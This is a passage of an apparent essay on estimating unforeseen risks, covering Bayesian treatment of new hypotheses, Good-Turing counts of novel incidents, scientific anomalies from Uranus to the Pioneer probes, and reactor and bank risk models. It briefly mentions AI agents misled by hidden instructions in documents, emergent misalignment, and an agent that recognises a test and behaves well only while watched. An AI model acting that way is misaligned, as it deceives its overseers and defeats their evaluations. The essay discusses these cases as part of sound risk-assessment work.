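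Crediting a new hypothesis with old evidence is risky because people can invent a hypothesis to fit whatever has happened. Suppose that after 20 tosses of a fair coin, someone proposes a theory on which exactly those 20 results were certain and the next will be heads. The theory makes the data about a million times more probable than a fair coin does, so even with a prior of 1% it ends up far more probable than the truth. If the next toss is tails, the theory is refuted, but someone can propose another that fits all 21 results. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that an endless stream of such hypotheses can keep an open-minded Bayesian from ever converging on the truth, even when the true hypothesis is on the list.

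Their repair limits the priors of new hypotheses and gives each one the likelihood that the analyst's earlier forecasts had on past data. A new hypothesis then gains no support from the data that inspired it and must be tested on later data. The inspector would have to test the strips again, perhaps on clean water. This rule is sensible for a safety team when new tests are easy to run, but it may be too strict after a rare accident, because the accident may be the only evidence there is.

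### What happens to the old probabilities

Adding a new hypothesis means lowering the probabilities of the old ones. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), they all lose the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a company thinks that its next serious incident has a 60% chance of coming from phishing, 30% from stolen passwords and 10% from a dishonest employee. It then learns that attackers can hide instructions in documents that its AI agent reads, and it gives this route 20%. The others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The method is called "reverse" because it adds possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating removes them, also keeping the ratios between those that remain.

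Karni and Vierø describe a state of the world by the consequence that each available action would have. Two actions and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine (3²), while discovering a third action raises it to eight (2³) by splitting every old state in two. They derive the rule for new consequences from the assumption that the discovery should not change which of two options a person prefers if the options differ only in the old states.

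The theory does not determine the 20% in the example. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where the prior comes from either. They later model people who expect to make discoveries and hold beliefs about how likely these are (Karni and Vierø 2016), but the probabilities still come from the people being modeled.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, raises a more serious doubt about whether people who have just learned that their picture of the world was incomplete should trust the ratios it gave them. In the company's example, the rule fails if an investigation finds that many of the incidents blamed on stolen passwords were really attacks through hidden instructions. The 20% should then come almost entirely from stolen passwords, which gives 60%, 10%, 10% and 20%. Keeping the old ratios is reasonable only if the company learns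 nothing about the old routes from the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

### Does history say how much to reserve?

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out particles that build the same part in the child. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material built both. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that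 nobody has thought of.

Michael Devitt, another philosopher, argues that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to those of today's. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives. Devitt's argument is strongest for mature sciences with well-tested methods. The study of AI risk is young and its experts still disagree about basic methods, so Stanford's warning applies more strongly there. But the warning is not quantitative, and an unconceived alternative could just as well show that a feared danger is impossible.

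### Counting the kinds seen once

When events repeat, the record itself can supply a number. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If N₁ of n recorded events are of a kind seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

Pr(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / n.

Suppose a company has recorded 60 AI incidents, and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/60, or 20%.

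This works because an incident that is the only one of its kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 59. Leaving out each incident in turn therefore gives 12 surprises in 60. The method doesn't require a list of the missing kinds or a guess at how many there are, but it is imprecise for short records. Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that the typical (root-mean-square) error is below 1/√n for n incidents, which for 60 incidents guarantees only that the typical error is below 13 percentage points.

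The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, and incident reports don't come with natural species.

| How the analysts sort the 60 incidents | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original categories | 12 | 20% |
| The 12 single incidents merged into four groups of three | 0 | 0% |
| A common kind with 18 incidents split into 18 separate kinds | 30 | 50% |

A safety team should settle on its categories before it counts incidents, and base them on something that affects decisions, such as whether the existing defences would have stopped the incident.

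The method assumes that incidents are independent. Suppose one criminal group caused 20 of the 60 incidents in a single campaign, with a technique nobody else used. If the team counts the campaign as one event, it has 41 events, 13 of them the only ones of their kind, and the estimate rises to 32%. The reports are also not a random sample of incidents. Journalists prefer novel stories, which biases the estimate upward, but failures that nobody recognises as failures are never recorded, which biases it downward.

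Like a holdout check, the method assumes that the process behind the incidents stays the same. But a new training method or tool can make failures possible that could not have happened before. For instance, few people had listed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

A team can check this assumption against its own record. Suppose that 8 of the first 40 incidents were the only ones of their kind, which gives an estimated 20% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. About four of the next 20 should then be of kinds not seen in the first 40. At that rate, the chance of ten or more is about 0.3%, so if that happens, the process has probably changed. Because the estimate is uncertain, the team should also try a higher rate. At 30%, the chance of ten or more is still only 5%.

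Even a good estimate of the chance of a new kind of incident doesn't give the chance of a new kind of catastrophe. If one of the 12 one-off incidents was severe, the same reasoning gives a 1 in 60 chance that the next incident will be both new and severe, though one case is very thin evidence. If the record contains no catastrophes, the estimate for a new kind of catastrophe is zero, but only because of the lack of data.

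### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting to assess catastrophes that have never happened. In underwriting, insurers estimate how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. The American government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

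Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of their process is meant to move one from the last group into the second:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its frequency and the loss it would cause.
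3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a total for all the observed and imagined risks.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figures.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the process repeats for as long as another round seems worth the cost.

For example, if the underwriters expect a catastrophe once in 200 years and a loss of $4 billion, it adds $20 million a year to the total. If analysts who don't write scenarios have a 25% chance of thinking of this catastrophe anyway, they leave out $15 million a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues call this difference the bias of the unspeculative analyst. They measure it against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, and they assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. They therefore show that speculation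 raises the estimate, but whether it also makes the estimate more accurate depends on how accurate the underwriters are.

The writers and the underwriters work separately because people who have spent weeks on a frightening story are badly placed to judge its probability. Underwriters can assess it calmly and give it a frequency close to zero. The process could reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. But if the underwriters share the writers' anxiety, a single scenario could push the total estimated risk past the point at which a regulator bans a technology.

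The amount of detail in a scenario also makes its frequency hard to estimate. A bombing on one corner of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening. To produce a useful frequency, the underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the scenario represents, and two groups could decide this very differently. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that which details matter for the estimate is an open question.

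They acknowledge other problems. Scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, though one can trigger another. Criminals could learn from the published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system could choose a harmful action that nobody had described, so some scenarios may have to stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to correct. The process also never estimates how much risk remains in scenarios that nobody knows about. A long file of scenarios might even make its owners overconfident that they have missed little.

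Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the idea is worthless is to try it. A company could start with ordinary incidents, which happen often enough to test it. Its writers would file their scenarios at the start of the year, and at the end the company would count how many of the new kinds of incident matched one. If only 3 of 20 did, the writers would have missed most of them, and the company should treat the underwriters' total as a small part of the risk. Someone other than the writers should judge the matches, because a vague enough scenario will match almost anything.

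## When an anomaly in science meant a new theory and when it did not

An incident that fits no existing scenario is an anomaly, an observation that the accepted model makes very improbable. A safety team that finds one can attribute it to a measurement error, correct an input, add something to the model or replace the model. Scientists have often faced this choice, and they have sometimes kept a failing theory and sometimes looked for a new one when they didn't need it. Popular histories favour the anomalies that brought down a theory, which makes that outcome seem more common than it is. Of the four main cases in this section, only one led to a new theory, a theory of gravity. The other three anomalies were explained by an undiscovered planet, a loose cable and waste heat.

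### Uranus and an unseen planet

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star, so later astronomers had positions from long before the discovery. No orbit fitted both the old positions and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of the planet's motion in 1821, blamed the old observers, but Uranus soon strayed from his tables too. The error almost disappeared around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

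Astronomers suggested several explanations for why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. A comet might have hit the planet around the time of its discovery, but a single blow could not explain why the error kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a thin medium slowing the planet fit the data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

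The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity. On 1 June 1846 he announced that an unseen planet would be at a longitude of 325° at the start of 1847, give or take about 10°. In August he refined the position and added that a good telescope should show the planet as a disc. Johann Galle in Berlin received a letter from him on 23 September and found Neptune that night, just under one degree from the predicted place. A planet placed at random along the zodiac would have had a 1 in 180 chance of being within one degree of that place.

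Le Verrier overestimated both Neptune's mass and its distance from the Sun. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that he gave the planet 36 times the Earth's mass and put it 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The true figures are about 17 and 30. The two errors partly cancelled out, because a heavier planet can exert the same pull from further away. These were parameter errors, which astronomers could correct once they could observe the planet.

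### Mercury and another unseen planet

Le Verrier also worked on Mercury. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) reports that he predicted a stage of Mercury's passage across the Sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, when the standard Berlin tables were off by 77 seconds. But Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, was moving round slightly faster than predicted. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives the unexplained part as 38 arcseconds a century in Le Verrier's 1859 analysis and 42.95 in Simon Newcomb's 1882 analysis. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

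The excess was tiny compared with the effects astronomers did understand. According to modern figures in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024), the perihelion appears to advance by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,026 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531. About 43 remain, less than 1% of the total.

In 1859, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. This was sensible, because the same reasoning had found Neptune 13 years earlier. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, soon reported that he had seen a small object cross the Sun in March of that year. Le Verrier visited him in December and announced the discovery in January 1860. Other astronomers searched for decades and never confirmed it, but Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that Vulcan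 existed, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012).

Vulcan was also too small to cause the advance of Mercury's perihelion that Le Verrier wanted to explain. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that it would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, rather than the proposed seventeenth. People might have seen a planet that massive in antiquity.

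Other repairs failed because they changed too much elsewhere. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* notes that a ring of dust or asteroids would have disturbed Mercury and Venus in ways that conflicted with observations. Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity so that the force fell with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose that exponent to produce Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but it also moves the closest point of every other body's orbit forward by about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. The Moon circles the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its closest point would advance by almost 140 extra arcseconds in that time, which astronomers would have noticed.

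In 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's analysis, Albert Einstein explained the advance of Mercury's perihelion with general relativity. The theory gives 42.98 arcseconds per century and has no exponent that anyone could adjust to fit Mercury. It also predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919.

Uranus and Mercury both deviated slightly but persistently from their predicted positions. Another planet explained Uranus's deviation and a new theory explained Mercury's, but nobody in 1859 could have told this from the anomalies alone. The difference became clear when astronomers looked for what each proposed explanation predicted.

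### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled 730 km from the CERN laboratory faster than light. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011), which appeared the next month, gave the excess speed as 7.4 km/s, enough for the neutrinos to arrive about 60 billionths of a second before light would. The paper already offered a theory to explain this, based on the waves that quantum physics associates with particles.

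Physicists had good reason to doubt OPERA's apparent finding that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within hours of the star's light. At OPERA's apparent speed, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, though, so a theorist could still reconcile the two observations by proposing that a neutrino's speed depends on its energy.

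The OPERA team had recorded 15,223 neutrinos, so its result was unlikely to be due to chance. But averaging over more neutrinos can't remove a timing error that affects them all. When the team repeated the measurement that autumn with shorter pulses, it got the same result because it used the same faulty timing equipment.

In February 2012 the OPERA team reported that a badly connected optical cable had delayed a timing signal. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, used a separate detector on the same beam and found a speed consistent with that of light. This second instrument helped to settle the question, unlike the faulty ground instrument in the ozone case, which had delayed the right answer. OPERA's corrected paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011), also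 reports a speed consistent with that of light. The anomaly lasted about five months.

### The drift of the Pioneer probes

The space probes Pioneer 10 and 11 slowed slightly more than predicted as they left the solar system. In *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, Anderson, Lau and colleagues put the unexplained acceleration towards the Sun at (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻⁸ cm/s². That is less than a ten-billionth of gravitational acceleration at the Earth's surface, but in a year it shifts a probe by more than 400 km.

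Heat was one possible cause. The probes ran on decaying plutonium, and if they radiated more heat away from the Sun than towards it, the recoil would slow them down. Anderson and colleagues argued that the data did not support the thermal models proposed by then. Some physicists tried new theories of gravity instead, and *Modelling the reflective thermal contribution to the acceleration of the Pioneer spacecraft* (2011) cites two of these.

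*A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* described a way to test whether heat caused the anomaly. Plutonium has a half-life of 87.74 years, so a push from its heat should fade at a similar rate. An analysis of 11.5 years of data had found no support for heat as the cause, but the plutonium's output falls by only 9% in that time. The 21% fall over 30 years would be easier to detect. Bertolami and Francisco (2008), in *Estimating radiative momentum transfer through a thermal analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly*, noted that a slow decline could fit the data.

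Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, built a detailed thermal model from design documents and the probes' temperature and power readings. The recoil force it predicted did not differ significantly from a separate estimate based on tracking data. Once they allowed for the recoil from heat, no unexplained acceleration remained. The first report of the anomaly had been published 14 years earlier, in 1998.

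A dissenting paper, *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015), attributes only about 12% of the drift to heat and calls the anomaly a mystery. But this figure is a weighted average of two thermal models, and averaging does not show which model is right. The agreement between two separate estimates in 2012 is better evidence of how much of the drift heat explains.

### Kuhn on anomaly and crisis

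The size of an anomaly is a poor guide to its cause. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives an example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics was wrong and the law could stay. The excess in Mercury's orbital motion was much smaller, less than 1%, yet it required a new theory.

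Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They treat a poor fit between theory and data as a puzzle, and if someone fails to solve it, they blame that person rather than the theory. Kuhn thought this was mostly reasonable because every theory has anomalies, and a scientist who stopped to examine each one would get little done.

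An anomaly leads to a crisis when something makes it more pressing, such as a conflict with a basic principle of the theory. It may also prevent a practical use, as errors in astronomy did for calendar makers before Copernicus, or the best experts may fail to explain it for a long time. One symptom of a crisis is that scientists patch the theory in many different ways. The phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and by the early 1770s it had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases.

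According to Kuhn, a crisis ends when scientists solve the problem within the old paradigm, set it aside for a later generation, or adopt a new paradigm. He says they never drop a paradigm without another to replace it, much as Ba's agent abandons a model only for a rival.

Kuhn describes well how scientists behave, but a crisis is not a reliable sign that a theory is wrong. He says that nobody seriously questioned Newton because of Mercury's orbit, and that the crisis that prepared the way for relativity came from problems with light and motion. Physicists also proposed new theories to explain the neutrinos and the Pioneer probes, but none was needed. Researchers may need some theory to work with, but a company can delay a release without one, so a safety team should not wait for a replacement before it gives up a bad model.

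### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a theory by how its supporters repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he assessed whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and supporters change the belt.

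Lakatos thought it was legitimate to repair a theory to explain an anomaly as long as the research programme was progressive, meaning that its repairs predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. In a degenerating programme, the repairs predict nothing new or their predictions fail. Adding Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus was progressive because it also predicted where Galle would find the new planet. Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. It had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when one happened in Russia instead, Marxists explained it afterwards.

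At first Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody already knew it. By that rule, relativity got no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. He later accepted an amendment from Elie Zahar, by which a known fact also counts if nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. The amendment is sensible, though it looks a little like a convenient repair itself. Einstein's theory could have given the wrong figure for Mercury, so getting it right was evidence for the theory. Hall's fit was not evidence for his exponent, because he chose the exponent to match Mercury's orbit.

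### Is the difference clear only afterwards?

In January 1860 Vulcan looked like a second Neptune, so anyone using Lakatos's distinction would have wrongly called the repair progressive. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a degenerating programme can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who had worked closely with Lakatos, argued that environmental explanations of IQ differences between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

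The philosopher Paul Feyerabend turned this problem into a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered. If they may continue with them, the distinction between degenerating and progressive programmes has no consequences, and Lakatos's method hardly differs from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to do, and that they could persist with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the dilemma an open problem.

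Not knowing which model will turn out to be right is less of a problem for a safety team, because it can keep researching a model without relying on it. It takes only a few analysts to keep developing a model with a poor record, and meanwhile the company can stop using it to justify a release, or a regulator can stop using it to justify a ban. If the model's record improves, they can start using it again. The team does still need to know how far to trust each model now.

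### Keeping a record of repairs

A team can therefore record each repair to its risk model as it makes it, noting what it changed, what new observation the change predicts and when that observation should appear. It adds the result later. The four cases show how well this might work.

| Anomaly | Repair | New prediction | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | An unseen planet | A planet near longitude 325° | Galle found it in 1846 | Astronomers confirmed it |
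| Mercury | An unseen planet | A planet inside Mercury's orbit | Lescarbault reported one in 1859 | Decades of searches failed |
| Neutrinos | Neutrinos can outrun light | Further measurements will show the same speed | OPERA's second run agreed in 2011 | ICARUS disagreed in 2012 |
| Pioneer | Recoil from heat | The drift fades as the plutonium decays | 11.5 years of data gave no support | A thermal model matched the drift in 2012 |

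In three of the four cases, the first result would have misled the team, supporting a wrong repair in two and counting against a right one in the third. The later results would not have misled it in any of the four, unless the dissenters about Pioneer are right. But reliable answers took from months for the neutrinos to decades for Mercury, and a company may have to decide sooner.

All three misleading results came from weak tests. Lescarbault was a single observer, OPERA's second run reused the faulty equipment, and the first Pioneer data covered too short a period. The record should therefore also state whether the test was independent of earlier ones and how likely it was to expose a wrong prediction. A team that followed these two rules would have marked all three results as undecided.

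Those rules come from the same cases they handle so well, so they need a fresh test. After the discovery of Neptune, small errors still seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus. Percival Lowell attributed them to a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto near the expected place, and any astronomer with a good telescope could confirm it. At that point, the record would have shown a success. But as Batygin and colleagues recount, Pluto's mass is only about 1/3,200 of Lowell's estimate. The errors disappeared when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5% after Voyager 2 flew past it, so there had been no real anomaly.

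The two rules work on Pluto if the record includes the predicted planet's expected size and brightness, but not if it contains only the position, because Pluto was about six times fainter than expected and showed no disc. A team should therefore write down how large an effect its repair requires, and check that whatever it finds is large enough to explain the anomaly.

The company that had 12 security incidents in one month could record its possible repairs like this.

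| Repair to the risk model | New prediction |
|---|---|
| The rate varies from month to month | A 62% chance of another month with six or more incidents within a year |
| One attacker caused all twelve | The logs show the same tools or addresses |
| Someone entered a backlog of reports | The original dates fall in earlier months |
| The month was a one-off, so leave it out | No similar month, if its supporters agree to count one as a failure |

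The company can check the second and third repairs within days. Checking the first, that the rate varies, takes longer, and a quiet year would be only weak evidence against it. A quiet year has a 38% probability if the rate varies and nearly 100% if the bad month was a one-off, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. A second bad month would be strong evidence against the one-off explanation, but its supporters could call that month a one-off too, so they should say in advance what would change their minds.

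A model that overstates a danger should be checked in the same way. Suppose it predicts that an AI agent will misbehave in a test, and the agent behaves well. Supporters of the model may answer that the agent recognised the test. That may be true, and if so, the agent should misbehave more often when testers disguise the test better. If it does, the repair to the model deserves some trust. If supporters treat every good result as further proof that the agent is hiding something, the team should write "none" in the column for new predictions.

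## Risk models that failed in engineering, finance and seismology

Astronomers took 56 years to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and the delay harmed nobody. But people also use models to decide how many backup generators a reactor needs, how much money a bank must hold and how high to build a sea wall. If one of those models leaves out the process that matters, the first clear anomaly may be a disaster.

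This section compares four such failures: a study of reactor accidents, the loss limits that banks used before 2008, the official forecast for earthquakes off north-east Japan, and the predicted yield of a hydrogen bomb. In each case, some evidence of the fault existed beforehand. They differ in whether better numbers could have fixed the model and in which check would have found the fault.

### One core melt in 20,000 years

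A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated how often a reactor core would melt. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and follow each safety system as it works or fails. It also drew fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. Where an accident needs several independent failures at once, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

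Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because each of three subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years (0.01³). Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the subsystems fail independently, with no shared cause. Rasmussen's team knew this and modelled some shared causes, but only within the accident sequences it had already selected for other reasons.

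The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group that included both critics and defenders of the study to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study's weak treatment of shared causes of failure lowered the estimate, while ignoring the operators' ability to improvise raised it.

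A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had shown both faults. It burned through the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the staff saved the reactor by improvising. The study had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents.

Lewis and colleagues found a mistake in the study's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the analysts wanted to estimate the chance that they would have failed sooner, when the danger was greater. They assumed that the valves failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% chance. But the valves failed because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. The analysts' formula does not suit a supply that runs out, since it would also give a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank a 14% chance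 of covering 500 miles on the next.

The reviewers disagreed about how much risk came from accidents that nobody had listed. Some argued that such accidents could not add much, because several hundred reactor-years had produced no clear warning of one, except perhaps the fire. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex machine. Von Hippel had the better argument, because the record was too short to justify that confidence. In 300 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no core melt is 98.5% if the true rate is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 86% if the rate is ten times higher.

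Six months after the review, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but they noticed in time, and their reactor was running at only 9% of full power.

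Three Mile Island is only partly evidence against Rasmussen's study. His team had named small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not acting on this. The study's structure was good enough here for regulators to see which risks needed attention.

### Which meltdowns count?

The nuclear industry defended the core-melt estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were at most about four times too optimistic and more likely too pessimistic. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, concluded from operating experience that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. One of its datasets included US Navy reactors, whose relevance Lewis and colleagues had questioned. Engineers did not discover until the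 mid-1980s that about half of the core at Three Mile Island had melted.

Raju later compared the industry's predictions with a much longer record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. A single tsunami caused three of these meltdowns, at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on reactor accidents, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years.

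The table shows how the choice of record affects the verdict on the 1975 estimate. It assumes that melts occur independently at a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years. The American figure for reactor-years is approximate.

| Record | Melts | Reactor-years | Expected melts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 0.72 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 15,247 | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 |
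| Raju, Fukushima as one event | 6 | 15,247 | 0.76 | 1 in 7,000 |
| American reactors only | 1 | 3,800 | 0.19 | 17% |

Raju says Fukushima should not be counted as one accident, because each reactor also adds its own years to the total. That is right for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But the last column assumes independent events, and the same wave hit all three reactors, so six, which counts Fukushima once, is the better number for the test.

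Restricting the count to American reactors is also defensible, because the study only covered American plants. No American utility used Chernobyl's design, but the Fukushima reactors closely resembled one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team examined in detail. The worldwide record is therefore decent evidence that the estimate was too low for reactors of that era, perhaps by a factor of eight to ten, but weak evidence about American plants.

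Raju himself disputed the industry's figures for newer designs, which range from one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years to one in 10 million. At the lowest of these rates, the eight accidents on record would be practically impossible. However, none of the eight happened in the newer designs, which could be far safer than the old ones. Raju answers that even an exponential improvement in safety over time would not reconcile the figures with the record. That answer assumes a smooth trend from old reactors to new ones, but Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that the rate of costly nuclear incidents dropped suddenly after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly constant.

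A total that is too low by a factor of ten looks like a parameter error, and multiplying every estimate by ten would fix it. That kind of correction would not have helped at Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly 12 fail together is about one in 100 billion. If such a tsunami comes once in a thousand years, this calculation is too low by a factor of about 100 million, and no realistic failure rate for a single generator would correct it.

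In 1978, Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among eight shared causes of failure, along with fires, earthquakes and human error. They advised plants to deal with each cause directly instead of relying on the number of backups. An analyst could have found the fault by asking which backups each cause would disable.

Analysts can also check a risk model against near misses, without waiting for a meltdown. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses near misses to estimate the rate of core damage. To take invented numbers, if a near miss happens once in 100 reactor-years and each has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a meltdown, the expected rate is one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. The 1 in 50 is the harder number to estimate, as the relief valves at Browns Ferry showed.

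### The loss a bank should exceed one day in a hundred

Banks that trade shares and bonds set their loss limits with a number called value-at-risk. The one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is the amount V for which

Pr(tomorrow's loss > V) = 1%.

A day on which the bank loses more than V is an exception. If the model is right, about one trading day in 100 should be an exception.

The most common way to calculate V is historical simulation. The bank works out how much its current investments would have lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. V is the fifth-largest loss, because five is 1% of 500. After two calm years V will be small, and in a crisis it may hardly change until the 500 days include about five large losses.

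Since the late 1990s, regulators have checked these models with the Basel backtest, named after the Swiss city where the international committee of bank supervisors meets. It is a predictive check whose test statistic is the number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones:

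- Green, with up to four exceptions: the regulator normally does nothing.
- Yellow, with five to nine: the bank must hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound.
- Red, with ten or more: the regulator presumes that the model is wrong and raises the capital requirement by a third.

A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k is

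Pr(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding this up from ten onwards gives 0.025%, so a correct model would land in the red zone about one year in 4,000. The chance of five or more is 10.8%, so about one correct model in nine leaves the green zone each year. But according to the committee's table, a wrong model whose losses exceed the limit on 3% of days, three times too often, still stays out of the red zone 78% of the time. The current rules from the BIS, the bank that hosts the committee, keep the same boundaries.

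In 2007, investors began to doubt the value of securities backed by American home loans, and prices fell across many markets at once. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade magazine *Risk*, says that the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter, its first since 1998. UBS's annual report later gave 29 for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008.

Northstar Risk sells risk software, so it had an interest in finding fault, but its *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) took its counts from other banks' own filings. The expected number for each period, in brackets, varies because some banks used a 95% level, at which one day in 20 should be an exception, and because some years are missing.

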